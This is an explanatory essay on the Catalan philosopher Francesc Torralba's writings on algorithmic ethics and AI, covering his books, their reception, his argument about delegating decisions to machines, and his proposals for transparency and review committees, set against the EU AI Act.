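# Francesc Torralba Roselló's books on the ethics of machines and artificial intelligence

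## Who is Francesc Torralba, what has he written about machines and AI, and how was it received?

Francesc Torralba Roselló is a Catalan philosopher and theologian at Ramon Llull University in Barcelona, where he was born in 1967. He writes in Catalan and Spanish, mainly on ethics and religion, and since at least 2013 he has also written about how digital technology affects people. His main book on the subject is *L'ètica algorítmica* (2022), or "Algorithmic Ethics". In 2025 he contributed a chapter on the same theme to a short book with two other authors.

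Torralba holds three doctorates. Edicions 62's press sheet for his book *L'ètica algorítmica* (2022) dates them to 1992 (philosophy, University of Barcelona), 1997 (theology) and 2018 (pedagogy), but the theology journal *Temes d'Avui* (2017) dates the theology doctorate to 1993. He did research in Copenhagen and Berlin, and he translates the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

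Torralba has spent much of his working life in Catholic institutions. *Bienaventuranzas para agnósticos* (2024), a notice from the Real Academia Europea de Doctores, of which he is a member, listed the posts he held that spring. He directed the Ethos Chair of Applied Ethics at Ramon Llull and the Chair of Christian Thought of the diocese of Urgell, in the Pyrenees, and he sat on the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department in charge of schools, universities and cultural affairs. In 2023 he won the Ratzinger Prize, an award for theology and related scholarship named after Pope Benedict XVI, born Joseph Ratzinger. His publisher credits him with more than a hundred books, and few of them are about machines. The book announced in the academy's notice, for instance, is an imagined exchange of letters about the Beatitudes.

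### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

An algorithm needs no computer. *Ética algorítmica* (2017), an article in the Spanish journal *Dilemata*, gives the classic definition: a list of instructions that leads a user to a particular answer, given the information available. Its example is a decision tree for getting dressed. You put in the temperature, the wind, the day of the year and whether it is raining, and the tree tells you which jacket to take from the wardrobe. (The title of the article also shows that "algorithmic ethics" was a phrase in academic Spanish five years before Torralba put it on a cover.)

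Artificial intelligence is harder to define, and Rosa Maria Alsina spends the first chapter of her 2025 book with Mejía and Torralba trying to do so. In the Catalan edition she starts with the dictionary of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan language academy, which defines AI as techniques and theories for building systems that can acquire and process knowledge. In the Spanish edition she uses the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, which defines it as the discipline of writing programs whose operations are comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. She then takes up a definition she attributes to the European Commission, under which AI is a machine's capacity to show human-like abilities such as reasoning, creativity and planning.

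Alsina distrusts that last one because she thinks it humanises the technology. She repeats a remark attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that granting a computer the ability to think is like granting a submarine the ability to swim. She prefers the engineer's description, in which AI is a branch of computing that simulates certain human capacities by using mathematical models to find patterns in large quantities of data. She also calls the Commission's definition optimistic, closer to a wish or a fear than to the reality at the time. Writing in 2024, she warned that any definition of AI could soon be obsolete. Her doubt about reasoning and planning has since become more dated than the definition she was criticising.

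Alsina stresses that the field of artificial intelligence is more than seventy years old. Its name dates from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. The field went through a long slump in the 1980s, when computing power and funding both fell short of the promises. It later grew because there was more data and machines were more powerful.

A modern system differs from the jacket tree because it relies on patterns in data. Somebody wrote the tree, and you can ask that person why it recommends the heavy coat at eight degrees and not at ten. If a program instead fits its own thresholds to a record of what thousands of people wore in different weather, nobody picks the number eight, although somebody does pick the record and the program's goal. The publisher's summary of Torralba's book lists robotics, "the algorithm" and artificial intelligence together, and a reader who asks by what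 criteria a machine decides has to distinguish rules a person wrote from those a program fitted to data.

### The books and chapters

Apart from *L'ètica algorítmica*, the writings collected here come from the Cátedra de Pensamiento Cristiano (the Chair of Christian Thought), which the diocese of Urgell holds every May. Torralba directs it, invites the speakers and usually gives one of the lectures. The lectures then appear as a small book with a preface by the archbishop. The audience is general, and the format limits each speaker to a few dozen pages.

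The tenth seminar, held in Sant Julià de Lòria, Andorra, in July 2013, was about technology. In the resulting volume by Cuní, Giner and Torralba, the journalist Josep Cuní discusses mass communication, the sociologist Salvador Giner discusses communication between persons, and Torralba discusses the search for meaning in digital society. Torralba's prologue characterizes the age with two words, uncertainty and the network. He argues that the network is a setting rather than a mere instrument like a hammer or a pair of pincers, because people work, buy, learn and form relationships inside it. In his view, a setting is never neutral, since it opens some possibilities and closes others. He credits the network with joining people's efforts across distance and blames it for leaving less room for intimacy and secrets. The prologue does not mention AI, but Torralba has kept its idea that people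 live inside their technology.

It returns, in a harsher tone, in the volume on biotechnology that Elena Postigo, Montserrat Esquerda and Torralba published in May 2022, based on online lectures from the year before. Postigo writes on the beginning of life and Esquerda on its end, while Torralba contributes the prologue and a philosophical critique of "technocentrism". By this he means idolatry of technology, a blind faith in what it can do, including, in the end, defeating death. He distinguishes this from technology itself, saying that devices used properly make life easier and less tiring, and that the trouble starts when people rank them above persons.

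Torralba also argues in the prologue that technology shapes character, strengthens some human abilities while letting others wither, and makes people more dependent on machines for even the simplest tasks. If that is true, putting technology back in its proper rank would not undo the effect, because people who do not idolise their phones also depend on them. He cites no studies to show that these abilities are withering. The four-page prologue reads like a sermon. It follows a citizen from birth in a robot-filled hospital to death in another, and draws on the German philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torralba credits with exposing a mentality in which everything exists to be exploited. It ends with a call for critical thinking and a slower daily life.

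*L'ètica algorítmica* followed five months later, on 26 October 2022. According to Edicions 62's summary, the book covers social networks, virtual life, robotics and the power of data, and Torralba looks for an ethical position between worship of technology and revulsion against it. In the press sheet, he asks citizens for clear criteria and a public debate about the society they want, warns that runaway technology could lead to "the worst of possible worlds", and calls his remedy "technological humanism". Ramon Llull University's repository uses the publisher's promotional summary word for word as its abstract, so it doesn't provide an independent description of the book.

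Torralba's 2025 chapter is "Hacia una algorética. Cuestiones abiertas" ("Towards an Algorethics. Open Questions"). "Algorethics" is a contraction of "algorithmic ethics", and Archbishop Joan-Enric Vives explains in his preface to the volume that Pope Francis had called for such an ethics in several messages. Vives writes that people are handing AI systems the capacity to decide without knowing what criteria operate in the decision, and he wants citizens to learn how the systems work inside. The volume prints the three lectures of the Chair's 2024 session: Alsina's on what AI is, Ricardo Mejía Fernández's on its social, political and economic implications, and finally Torralba's.

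The book's two editions came out together in May 2025, the Catalan one from Pagès editors and the Spanish one from Milenio. In the Catalan edition, Torralba's chapter is titled "Cap a una algorètica. Qüestions obertes". Both imprints share an address in Lleida and used the same printer.

In the book's opening chapter, Alsina and colleagues describe AI as simply a tool, with no intentions or free will, whereas Torralba had denied in two prologues that technology is simply a tool. The two views are compatible if Alsina means only that software has no desires, and Torralba only that it can still change its users' lives. But someone who thinks of AI as a tool will try to teach people to use it well, while someone who thinks of it as a setting around people will worry about those who never chose to use it but have to live with its results.

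| Original title and English translation | Language | Publisher and date | ISBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "La recerca de sentit en la societat digital" ("The Search for Meaning in Digital Society"), chapter, from p. 47 | Catalan | Pagès editors, from the seminar of July 2013 | 978-84-9975-491-8 |
| "Crítica del tecnocentrisme. Una aproximació filosòfica" ("A Critique of Technocentrism. A Philosophical Approach"), chapter, from p. 65 | Catalan | Pagès editors, May 2022 | 978-84-1303-369-3 |
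| *L'ètica algorítmica* ("Algorithmic Ethics"), book, 189 pp. | Catalan | Edicions 62, 26 October 2022 | 978-84-297-8061-1 |
| "Cap a una algorètica. Qüestions obertes" ("Towards an Algorethics. Open Questions"), chapter, from p. 51 | Catalan | Pagès editors, May 2025 | 978-84-1303-643-4 |
| "Hacia una algorética. Cuestiones abiertas", the same chapter, from p. 53 | Spanish | Milenio, May 2025 | 978-84-19884-85-5 |

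The table includes only works whose title or prologue makes clear that they are about machines or AI. Torralba has written a hundred books and has surely discussed the subject elsewhere. For example, he contributed to the 2017 issue of Temes d'Avui, whose main section was about artificial intelligence, but that doesn't establish that his own piece was about AI.

The 2022 book probably has no Spanish translation. A January 2023 news item from his university, La Salle-URL's *Dr. Francesc Torralba reflects on the current challenges of ethics* (2023), calls it *La ética algorítmica*, but no Spanish publisher or ISBN goes with that title, and the item appeared only three months after the Catalan original. The university's press office most likely just translated the name. *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for Machines", Ariel, 2019) is a different book, by José Ignacio Latorre, as the review *Etica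 para máquinas* (2021) in the journal *Mediaciones Sociales* confirms.

Torralba's latest success, *Anatomia de l'esperança* ("Anatomy of Hope"), won the Josep Pla Award, a Catalan literary prize, for 2026. Diari Catalunya, in *Francesc Torralba wins the 58th Josep Pla Award*, presented it as a map for uncertain times. A later report, *Francesc Torralba publishes essay 'Anatomy of Hope', winner of the Pla Prize*, names its themes and examples: hope against nihilism, the struggle for better working conditions, Gandhi, Kafka, and Munch's *The Scream*. The report does not list AI among them. The essay could still include a page or two on machines, but the prize is not evidence of how readers received his work on AI.

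### Reception

No signed review of *L'ètica algorítmica* or the 2025 chapter has turned up in the Catalan or Spanish press or in a scholarly journal, although the indexes could easily have missed a notice in a local paper or a diocesan magazine. Most of the coverage comes from people who had invited him to speak or who employ him.

His own university has been the most active. The news item from La Salle-URL covers an online seminar he gave to students on a master's degree he teaches. Half of it repeats the publisher's summary almost phrase by phrase. The other half is more useful because it reports that the book is based on six theses and quotes him on one of them, about the criteria machines use to make decisions and the discrimination that can result. Two years later, another school of the university hosted a talk by him on the ethics of generative AI, which produces text and images. In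 its notice, IQS-URL (2025) calls him "renowned" and stresses his demand for interdisciplinary commissions.

The Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Spain, reported on a lecture Torralba gave to a course on the Church's social teaching, which the foundation had helped to organise. It called the lecture masterly and relayed his complaint that AI has "kidnapped" the great concepts that make people human. Other speakers that day discussed disinformation, jobs and rights, and the report mentions no one disagreeing with him.

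The one substantial piece from outside these circles is *Francesc Torralba* (2026), an interview by Javier Correa Román that the philosophy magazine Filosofía & co. published on 16 October 2026. Correa Román begins with small decisions we hand over to machines, such as the route to work, tonight's series and Saturday's restaurant. He then asks what happens when, for the same convenience, we let machines decide whom we hire or whom we love. He describes the machine as a thing that feels neither anguish nor guilt and never has to live with its decisions. Anguish and guilt are also Kierkegaard's terms, which suits an interview with Torralba, his translator. The introduction is warm towards Torralba and doesn't evaluate his books.

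The magazine took its headline from his remark that technologists have become the new messiahs. In the 2022 prologue, he had complained that people turn technical objects into saviours. Four years later, he extends that criticism to the people who make them.

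## What does Torralba think people lose when machines decide for them?

Torralba thinks they lose some of their freedom. La Salle-URL, reporting on his seminar of January 2023, put the diagnosis in one sentence: more and more artefacts make decisions for people, which implies that people are giving away their capacity for free will. The wording is the university's, and it skips a step. Written out in full, the argument is:

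1. Machines make more and more of the decisions that people used to make.
2. To make a decision is to exercise one's freedom.
3. So people who let a machine decide for them give away some of their freedom.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and few people would reject the second. The conclusion is ambiguous, because it could mean that people lose chances to decide or that they lose the ability to decide. Someone who lets a phone choose Saturday's restaurant has given up one chance, and can still decide next Saturday. To conclude that people are losing the ability itself, Torralba has to add that those who stop deciding get worse at it. He makes a claim of that kind in his 2022 prologue on technocentrism but gives no evidence for it, so this step is the least supported part of the argument.

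Others in Spain share the worry. Toro (2026), in *Mercè Conangla*, interviewed a psychologist who speaks of "delegated conscience" and of the risk of ceding to AI what makes us human. (The Spanish word, *conciencia*, means both conscience and consciousness, so the phrase covers more than Torralba's complaint about decisions.)

### From the restaurant to the job interview

In Filosofía & co., the interviewer Correa Román, not Torralba, lists decisions ranging from which route to take to work and which series to watch tonight to whom we hire and whom we love. The list suggests that the same convenience gradually leads people from handing over small decisions to handing over larger ones, but these decisions differ in more than size.

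A driver who follows a bad route loses ten minutes of their own time. When a company recommends a series, its own interests are also involved, because it wants the viewer to keep watching. Casacuberta, a philosopher who writes about algorithmic injustice, points out that organisations already use machine learning to decide who will repay a loan and who is the best candidate for a job. An employer who leaves the shortlist to a program willingly gives up some freedom. Hiring differs from the other two cases because the applicant, who is also affected, never had that decision to give away. An argument about the freedom of the person who delegates therefore can't explain what is wrong when a program unfairly rejects an applicant, and Torralba needs his separate complaint about discrimination to do so.

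Love is a harder case, though one of Torralba's articles makes it look less alarming. *Espiritualidad y transhumanismo, autotrascendencia y humildad óntica* (Torralba, 2022) discusses transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Drawing on the German philosopher Odo Marquard, Torralba writes that people do not choose the encounter with another person, but that continuing or ending the bond is a personal decision. By that standard, people lose little when a dating app arranges the encounter, since they don't choose whom they sit next to at a wedding either, but they would lose a great deal if they let the app tell them whether to stay in the relationship.

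### Maps, doctors and algorithms

People who follow a map or take a doctor's advice also let someone else settle a question for them, and we don't usually think they have given up their free will. Choosing whom to rely on is itself a free act, and often a sensible one. If Torralba objects to relying on algorithms but not on doctors, he has to explain how the two differ.

Torralba's own answer is that people don't know the criteria a machine uses. They don't know how the algorithm was made, or by whom, and he demands that they be told. This is a real difference between machines and human advisers, but patients don't know most of a doctor's criteria either. Not knowing the purpose of advice seems worse than not knowing the method behind it. Patients know what a doctor is for, and they can ask for reasons or get a second opinion. A viewer can't tell whether a streaming service recommends a series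 because she would enjoy it or because the company paid to make it.

Some automated decisions are also harder to escape than others. In *Ex Machina* (2022), El Boomeran's extract from a Catalan book, Torralba complains that we have delegated the management of our lives to algorithms and now depend on them in practice. That is too strong for a driver following a suggested route to work, who can leave it at any turn, but about right for a job seeker in a trade where every large employer uses screening software. Torralba's earlier idea of the network as a setting that people live inside supports his complaint, because people can't dismiss a setting as they can a doctor.

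Losing some skills matters more than losing others. Someone who can no longer read a map is in trouble when their phone battery dies. But a manager who can no longer judge job candidates also can't tell when hiring software evaluates them badly, which makes it hard to take the decision back from the software even if nobody forbids it.

A more useful test comes from the philosopher Júlia Pareto, who discusses robots in care work in Atalayar's *The great ethical risk of AI is the abdication of human freedom*. She accepts that robots could help to feed and dress people and assist them with exercises, which would leave carers more time for the part of the work that depends on the relationship. But she objects to delegating such tasks before anyone has reflected on what care is for, and she calls this the abdication of freedom. By her test, trusting a doctor is harmless because the patient has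 usually thought about why she is there. The test also fits Torralba's call for a public debate on the society people want, and he could adopt it without giving up any of his own argument.

Even Pareto's test is harder to apply to AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task from one instruction. Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, introduces the Italian philosopher's thesis that AI is agency, not intelligence, because it acts and produces effects without understanding anything. A traveller with a map can see the route before setting out, but one who tells an agent to organise the trip has thought only about the destination and perhaps the price. The agent may then settle twenty other questions the traveller never knew were open, such as which hotel to drop when the money runs short. Nobody can reflect in advance on choices they don't know about, so Torralba's first premise is truer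 here than it was when he gave his seminar.

### Anguish and guilt

Correa Román's contrast between people and a machine without anguish or guilt recalls Kierkegaard, but in his articles on transhumanism Torralba bases the contrast on vulnerability and doesn't draw on Kierkegaard. Torralba (2018), in *Escatologia transhumanista. El sobrehome nietzscheà i el posthumà*, argues that fear and compassion depend on our being fragile. If we were omnipotent, we wouldn't fear for ourselves or others, and we couldn't feel compassion, because compassion means suffering with someone else. He is writing about the invulnerable "posthuman" that transhumanists hope for, but the point also applies to software that nothing can hurt.

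Torralba made the case against machines more directly in the lecture covered in Fundación Pablo VI's *La IA no es ética o justa*. He said that human intelligence develops in a body, and that pain changes how a person thinks, just as being in love changes how they see life. He challenged the idea that thinking is only calculating, and concluded that artificial intelligence can never be similar to human intelligence. In the 2022 article, he had written that computers follow a rigid yes-or-no logic, while the human mind has nuances, indecision and a sense of humour.

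That last argument is weak, because a nerve cell also either fires or stays silent, and language models that run on zeros and ones assign probabilities to many possible words and can handle irony. His remark in the lecture that human life can't be calculated or predicted fits poorly with his worry about delegation. People let an algorithm make their small choices because it predicts what they will like, and if it couldn't, they would delegate little to it.

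The claim about feeling is stronger, but it proves less than Torralba suggests. In *Poden pensar les màquines?*, Vicens (2021) sets out four theses on artificial intelligence: it is equivalent to human intelligence, it will surpass and perhaps dominate human intelligence, it is essentially different, or it can imitate human intelligence and get at least the same results. Torralba holds the third. But a machine could be essentially different from a person and still get the same results, and an employer who only wants good staff may not care what the machine feels.

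Guilt matters because it makes people hesitate before a decision and try to repair the damage afterwards. A rejected applicant needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it if it was wrong, not software that feels bad about it. According to Fundación Pablo VI, the engineer Sara Lumbreras made much the same point on the day of Torralba's lecture, saying that we cannot ask AI to be just, but we can ask humans to act with justice. On this view, the danger of a machine without guilt is that people can use it to avoid their own, as when a manager who would have lain awake over a dismissal says that the system recommended it.

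If so, we should worry about delegation for which nobody is accountable, and some kinds are much worse than others. In Perfil's *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), the German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn says that letting machines make moral decisions may be acceptable in some areas but not in others. If anyone programs machines to make life-and-death decisions, she thinks the state should define the algorithms, and that even the state may not choose principles that sacrifice innocent people. Torralba's argument from free will, at least as his university reported it, doesn't separate minor decisions from grave ones, so people lose the same thing whether a machine decides about the restaurant or the hospital bed.

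### Fetishists, haters and new messiahs

In his articles, Torralba explains why he rejects both technological fetishism and anti-technological revulsion. In 2022 he complained of "tecnólatras", worshippers of technology who praise its progress and forget its toll on people. On the same page he grants that technology prevents some suffering, but says it also creates new ills and risks. In *Del transhumanisme al posthumanisme*, Torralba (2017) welcomes artificial limbs, hearing devices and bionic eyes.

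Torralba spends far more effort on technology's worshippers than on its haters. The Spanish philosopher Marcos Alonso has studied the haters in a history of "artefactophobia", which Scolari (2026) reviews in *Apocalypse Now. Los sapiens contra la tecnología*. Alonso sees beds, coffee, language, law and smartphones as parts of a second nature that supports people before they notice it. There was therefore never a time when people decided unaided, which is a problem for anyone who mourns one. Torralba can accept this and still ask who built the latest part of that second nature, and for whose benefit.

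Torralba's middle position is also the usual one in the Catholic institutions where he speaks. Archbishop Vives, in his preface to the book by Alsina, Mejía and Torralba, contrasts the medical uses of AI with apocalyptic visions of it. The bishop who closed the Fundación Pablo VI event said that catastrophism paralyses people.

In his 2022 press sheet, Torralba warns of the "worst of possible worlds", reversing a phrase from his 2017 article, where he described transhumanism as a movement that proclaims progress towards the best of possible worlds. He calls runaway technology *desbocada*, the Catalan adjective for a horse that has bolted. In the press sheet, he doesn't describe the worst world or say what would have to happen for it to come about.

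Torralba's charge that technologists are "new messiahs" builds on ideas he expressed before the 2022 prologue. In 2017 he wrote that techno-optimists regard technology as the redeemer of all society's ills. A year later he called transhumanism a substitute myth that fills the space left by the great political and religious stories and aims at a being with the attributes of God. In 2022 he counted technology among the new deities that have replaced the exiled God.

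Others besides theologians make this comparison. In OEIAC's *Preguntes de cap de setmana 87*, Catalonia's observatory for the ethics of AI likens transhumanism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) to religions with their own apocalypse. But calling a forecast religious does not show that it is false. The comparison works better as a point about trust. People follow a messiah without asking for credentials, and a public that treats the makers of AI that way has delegated a larger decision than the choice of a restaurant.

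### Transhumanism and superintelligence

Torralba has written at length about transhumanism. According to RAED's *Francesc Torralba publishes the conferences held by the Club of Rome*, he also coordinated a lecture series on the subject and wrote the opening study of the resulting book. The series grew out of a 2016 round table in Barcelona on whether immortality is a dream or a nightmare.

Torralba also discusses superintelligence, but mostly as something other people believe in. In a 2017 article, he explained the "singularity" of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil as the arrival of the first superintelligent system able to improve itself or build systems cleverer than itself, which could then do the same. He ended the article with a quotation from Kurzweil and did not respond to it. He also listed the four futures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers possible for humanity: extinction,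 repeated collapse, stagnation and posthuman evolution. He noted that Bostrom takes extinction seriously, but discussed it only briefly before turning to prosthetic limbs.

No text or talk has turned up in which Torralba himself warns that people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. His closest approach to the idea is the image of the bolting horse. He may leave the risk out because he believes machines can't think as we do, but that doesn't justify the omission, since a system that feels nothing could still be hard to stop. Transhumanist forecasts may also have put him off. In 2018 he recounted some from about twenty years earlier, including predictions that natural food would be banned in 2013 and that the last human being would die in 2100 and be stuffed for a museum. The food ban never came, but a failed forecast about food is poor evidence about superintelligence.

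Torralba's main objection to transhumanism makes his argument about delegation harder to defend. In 2022 he criticized the movement for wanting to make everything in life a choice. Following Marquard, he argued that people die too soon to choose everything about themselves and should receive much of what they are as a gift. If that is right, having fewer decisions to make isn't always a loss, and a person who lets an app choose the restaurant might only be accepting human limits.

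The same article suggests a way out through Marquard's distinction between what we can change and what comes to us by fate, such as our parents or the century of our birth. A company sets an algorithm's goal and chooses its data, and could have chosen otherwise, so the algorithm's decision is not fate, though it can feel that way to the person who receives it. That person therefore has no duty to accept it in the way Torralba recommends accepting birth and death.

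## What rules and institutions does Torralba propose, and would they work?

If an algorithm's decision is not inevitable, the people it affects need some way to question it. In his January 2023 seminar, Torralba made four proposals. He wants the public to know who made an algorithm, how they made it and what criteria they followed. He wants independent, multidisciplinary committees to check algorithms against the Constitution (presumably Spain's) and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He wants engineers to work with philosophers, mathematicians with humanists and physicists with theologians. He also wants more diversity in how people program and evaluate algorithms.

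The four proposals call for someone to act, so they are different from the book's six theses, which are claims about what algorithms do. La Salle-URL identifies only the thesis on discrimination, and no list of the other five has been found.

Torralba's most detailed proposals appeared before the book. He wrote *Ètica algorítmica i perspectiva de gènere* (2021), a study of gender bias in hiring software, with Núria Tria, Mar Rosàs and Guillem Martí. The transparency agency of the Barcelona metropolitan area paid for the study and later republished it in its magazine, Lux Barcelona (2022). The study ends with fifteen measures. It doesn't show which of the four wrote what, so Torralba put his name to these measures but may not have worded them himself.

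### What transparency can show

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an algorithm's criteria or data cause some people to be treated worse without justification. The study in Lux Barcelona distinguishes algorithms that reproduce discrimination already present in society from those that create it because they learned from unrepresentative data. Its main example is a recruitment system that Amazon abandoned after finding that it favoured men. The study describes this case three times, twice attributing the bias to a staff record made up mostly of men and once to keywords that women used less often in their applications. Both explanations could be true, but the study should have reconciled them, especially since its subject is transparency.

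The four authors also explain why transparency is difficult. A company may keep its algorithm secret, and if it publishes the code, most people can't read it. The authors consider the worst problem to be that even an expert may be unable to turn the calculations of a system that learned from data into reasons a person would recognise. They give the example of Twitter, which from 2017 let users see which interests it had assigned to them but not how it had worked them out.

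Torralba's demand works best against secrecy. He knows it is not enough. According to IQS-URL, he said in his 2025 talk that making algorithms explainable is essential "but not easy". That may be why he spoke in 2023 of "translation" between languages. La Salle-URL's account of that remark is hard to follow, but he probably meant that someone has to put technical language into words that other people can question.

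### An illustration: the hiring filter

In an invented example, a company's filter accepts 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. If the filter treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide only about twice in a thousand rounds of hiring. So the gap needs explaining, though the cause may not be discrimination.

Suppose people wrote the filter's rules. Torralba's questions about who made it, how, and by what criteria can then be answered in full. The personnel department and a contractor wrote three rules requiring a relevant degree, three years' experience and no career break longer than a year. The rule about breaks already looks suspicious. According to the company's records, 45 people in each group meet the degree and experience requirements, and the rule about breaks then removes 5 of them from group A and 25 from group B. That rule accounts for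 the whole gap, so the company has to defend it or drop it.

Now suppose the system learned from ten years of the company's hiring decisions. A software firm made it by fitting a model to those decisions, and it favours applicants who resemble the people managers used to hire. These answers are useful because the old decisions may have been unfair. But nobody wrote a rule about career breaks, and nobody can find one by reading the model's millions of numbers. Deleting names and sex from the CVs may not help either. The study points out that a program can detect the pattern of breaks and part-time jobs in women's careers.

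Torralba's question about criteria therefore works only if somebody chose them. The study partly acknowledges this, correctly stating that the designers of a learning system may not understand its behaviour. But it also states that algorithms "can be controlled perfectly" because they only follow orders. The claim about perfect control is wrong for any learning system.

A committee could learn more by testing results. It might start with the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that a group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is half of group A's, and group B would need 32 acceptances to pass. The rule gives only a rough warning, and according to the study it doesn't correspond to European law, although software sold in Europe applies it.

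The committee would then have to find out how many applicants could do the job. Suppose independent assessors find 50 suitable people in each group, and everyone the filter accepted is among them. The filter has then passed 80% of the suitable people in group A and only 40% of those in group B, which is strong evidence against it. But if the assessors find 50 suitable people in group A and 25 in group B, the same totals of 40 and 20 mean that the filter has passed 80% of both, and the gap arose before anyone sent in a CV.

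The committee could also resubmit group B's 80 rejected CVs with the career breaks filled in and nothing else changed. If 20 of them now pass, the committee will know that the filter penalises breaks without inspecting the model's internals.

Torralba and his colleagues rightly ask for checks of this kind. They want employers to review a system's results once it is in use, paying particular attention to suitable applicants it rejected, and to publish anonymised outcomes for others to study. These checks work only if someone has recorded which group each applicant belongs to, so an employer who deletes that information to be fair makes unfair treatment harder to detect.

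### Could the committees do the job?

Committee members may not understand what they are reviewing. Torralba said in 2025 that humanists don't understand how AI works technically and that technologists have trouble identifying ethical dilemmas. He proposes bringing them together, along with young people, old people, and representatives of different cultures and religions. That would make a committee more representative, but someone who represents pensioners may know nothing about error rates. A better answer is for the committee to hire people to run the tests, as a court calls expert witnesses, and then judge whether the results are acceptable. Torralba partly proposes this too, since the 2021 study calls for independent audit agencies.

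Companies may also refuse to let a committee inspect their algorithms. The study concedes that trade secrets and unreadable code would limit any national body that audited algorithms. The best reply is that testing a filter requires a supply of CVs and the filter's decisions, but not its code. The study adds that employers should refuse to buy software if they can't find out what it does to prevent bias. But it reports that researchers who wanted to examine such products found only three, HireVue, Pymetrics and Applied, with any public information of this kind. An employer who followed the advice at the time would have had few products to choose from.

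The hardest problem is whether Torralba's committees would have any power. La Salle-URL describes them as reviewing algorithms, but nothing in its account suggests that they could stop one. According to the study in Lux Barcelona, ethics should be built into the design, and governance based on sanctions is not what is needed at first. Yet the study also calls for compulsory measures against bias, without specifying who would enforce them. Companies are most likely to ignore an advisory committee when following its advice would be expensive. The best reply is that committees can be given binding power, as in medicine, where the law forbids a clinical trial to begin without an ethics committee's approval. A city could likewise refuse to buy hiring software that had not passed its committee's tests. Torralba does not make this reply, and he would have to give sanctions a larger role to adopt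 it.

### Rights, trade-offs and public debate

Even a committee with experts, access and a veto would need to know what to forbid. In the case with 50 suitable applicants in group A and 25 in group B, a company that must accept 30 people from each group has to turn away 20 suitable people from A and accept at least 5 unsuitable ones from B. If it must instead give suitable people the same chance whatever their group, it can accept 40 from A and 20 from B. Both policies can be defended on grounds of equality. The Universal Declaration and the Spanish Constitution forbid discrimination, but neither specifies which policy to use.

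The study gives another example, a London hospital with one resuscitation bed for heart patients. The doctor on duty asks a patient's age in order to keep the bed for someone younger. The rights to life and equal treatment don't settle who should get the bed.

Torralba and his co-authors write that a democratic society should decide publicly which criteria algorithms use, how much to delegate to them and how to control them. This proposal applies his technological humanism, the view that human beings should set technology's ends through ethics and public debate. In the press sheet for his book, Torralba calls for the debate to take place in the middle of the *agora*, the public square of a Greek city, and for this humanism to have a broad base. *Ética algorítmica*, a notice from the Real Academia Europea de Doctores, reports that the book won the Bones Lletres prize for humanistic essays.

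Torralba gives few details of how the debate would work as an institution, and doesn't say who would convene it or how it would end. He admits that diversity makes consensus harder, but answers that it makes a committee more representative. That is true, but it doesn't help members who still disagree after the discussion. He also said in 2025 that people can't waste time on hypothetical debates about AI's distant future, which fits poorly with his wish for citizens to decide what tomorrow's society should be like.

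A fuller reply, which Torralba does not give, is that committees could publish their decisions with reasons and treat them as precedents, much as courts have done to make broad rights usable. Rights are also enough to settle easy cases, such as a filter that rejects every woman, without a public debate.

One passage in the study suggests that users might choose their AI's moral frame of reference, including a religious or cultural one, and take out insurance against the consequences, which might not always be legal. An employer could then choose a frame in which women should stay at home. The passage is speculative, but it contradicts the demand that every algorithm respect universal rights.

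### Algorethics and religion

The word "algorethics" has a Catholic history. Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan who teaches moral theology in Rome, popularised it. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which uses the term for six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Torralba's demands for transparency and against discrimination fit these principles easily, but the list does not include his independent committees.

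Others have used the word since. Gamboa-Bernal (2024) introduced it to readers of a bioethics journal in *Algor-ética y una mirada bioética a la inteligencia artificial*. In a student thesis, Chavez Macias turned the Rome Call's principles into a guide for designers that includes software libraries for reducing bias. The guide is more practical than most writing on the subject.

Pope Francis addressed heads of state as well as Catholics in *Missatge del Papa per a la 57a Jornada Mundial de la Pau* (2023), the Catalan text of his message for the World Day of Peace. He asked how digital technology would affect society and peace. In a later message, which Opus Dei published in Catalan, he wrote that algorithms are not neutral and called for ethical regulation of their discriminatory effects and an international treaty. Torralba's study had made the same point about neutrality in 2021, citing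 the French sociologist Dominique Cardon and no religious source.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. One of them was the Dicastery for Culture and Education, on which Torralba sits. The note treats human intelligence as embodied and relational, much as he does in his lectures, but this doesn't show that he helped write it. Leo XIV, elected that May, kept AI on the Vatican's agenda. He explained his choice of name partly by comparing AI to the industrial revolution that Leo XIII faced.

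Archbishop Vives's preface to the 2025 volume by Alsina and colleagues belongs to this tradition. He bases his case on human dignity and the common good, which he calls central to the Church's social teaching since Leo XIII, and he wants all the great spiritual traditions involved because AI affects all humanity. These are Vives's views. The publisher's sample ends before Torralba's chapter, whose title shows only that he has adopted the word "algorethics" and thinks its questions are still open. The closest evidence of his thinking is a talk he gave four months before the book came out, in which he asked which decisions people should delegate to AI and by what criteria.

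None of Torralba's main proposals requires belief in God. He measures algorithms against a constitution and a declaration that people of any faith or none can accept, and an atheist has the same reasons as a believer to test a hiring filter. He wants theologians to work with physicists, and religious representatives to sit on committees, but a secular reader can accept these representatives, like those of the young and the old, because they speak for people whom algorithms affect. Religion matters more to his account of human beings. In the lecture reported by Fundación Pablo VI, he included in human intelligence a "spiritual intelligence" connected with a metaphysical awakening, but his proposals don't depend on this idea.

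### The EU AI Act in December 2026

European law already covers much of this. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk and lists software for screening job applicants as high-risk. The rules for such software are not yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties.

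| Torralba's proposal | Nearest rule in the AI Act for hiring software | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose who made the algorithm, how, and by what criteria | Makers must document the system and instruct employers in its use; employers must tell applicants that they use it | No |
| Independent, interdisciplinary committees | None; makers assess their own systems, and national authorities can investigate them and order them off the market | Not yet for hiring software |
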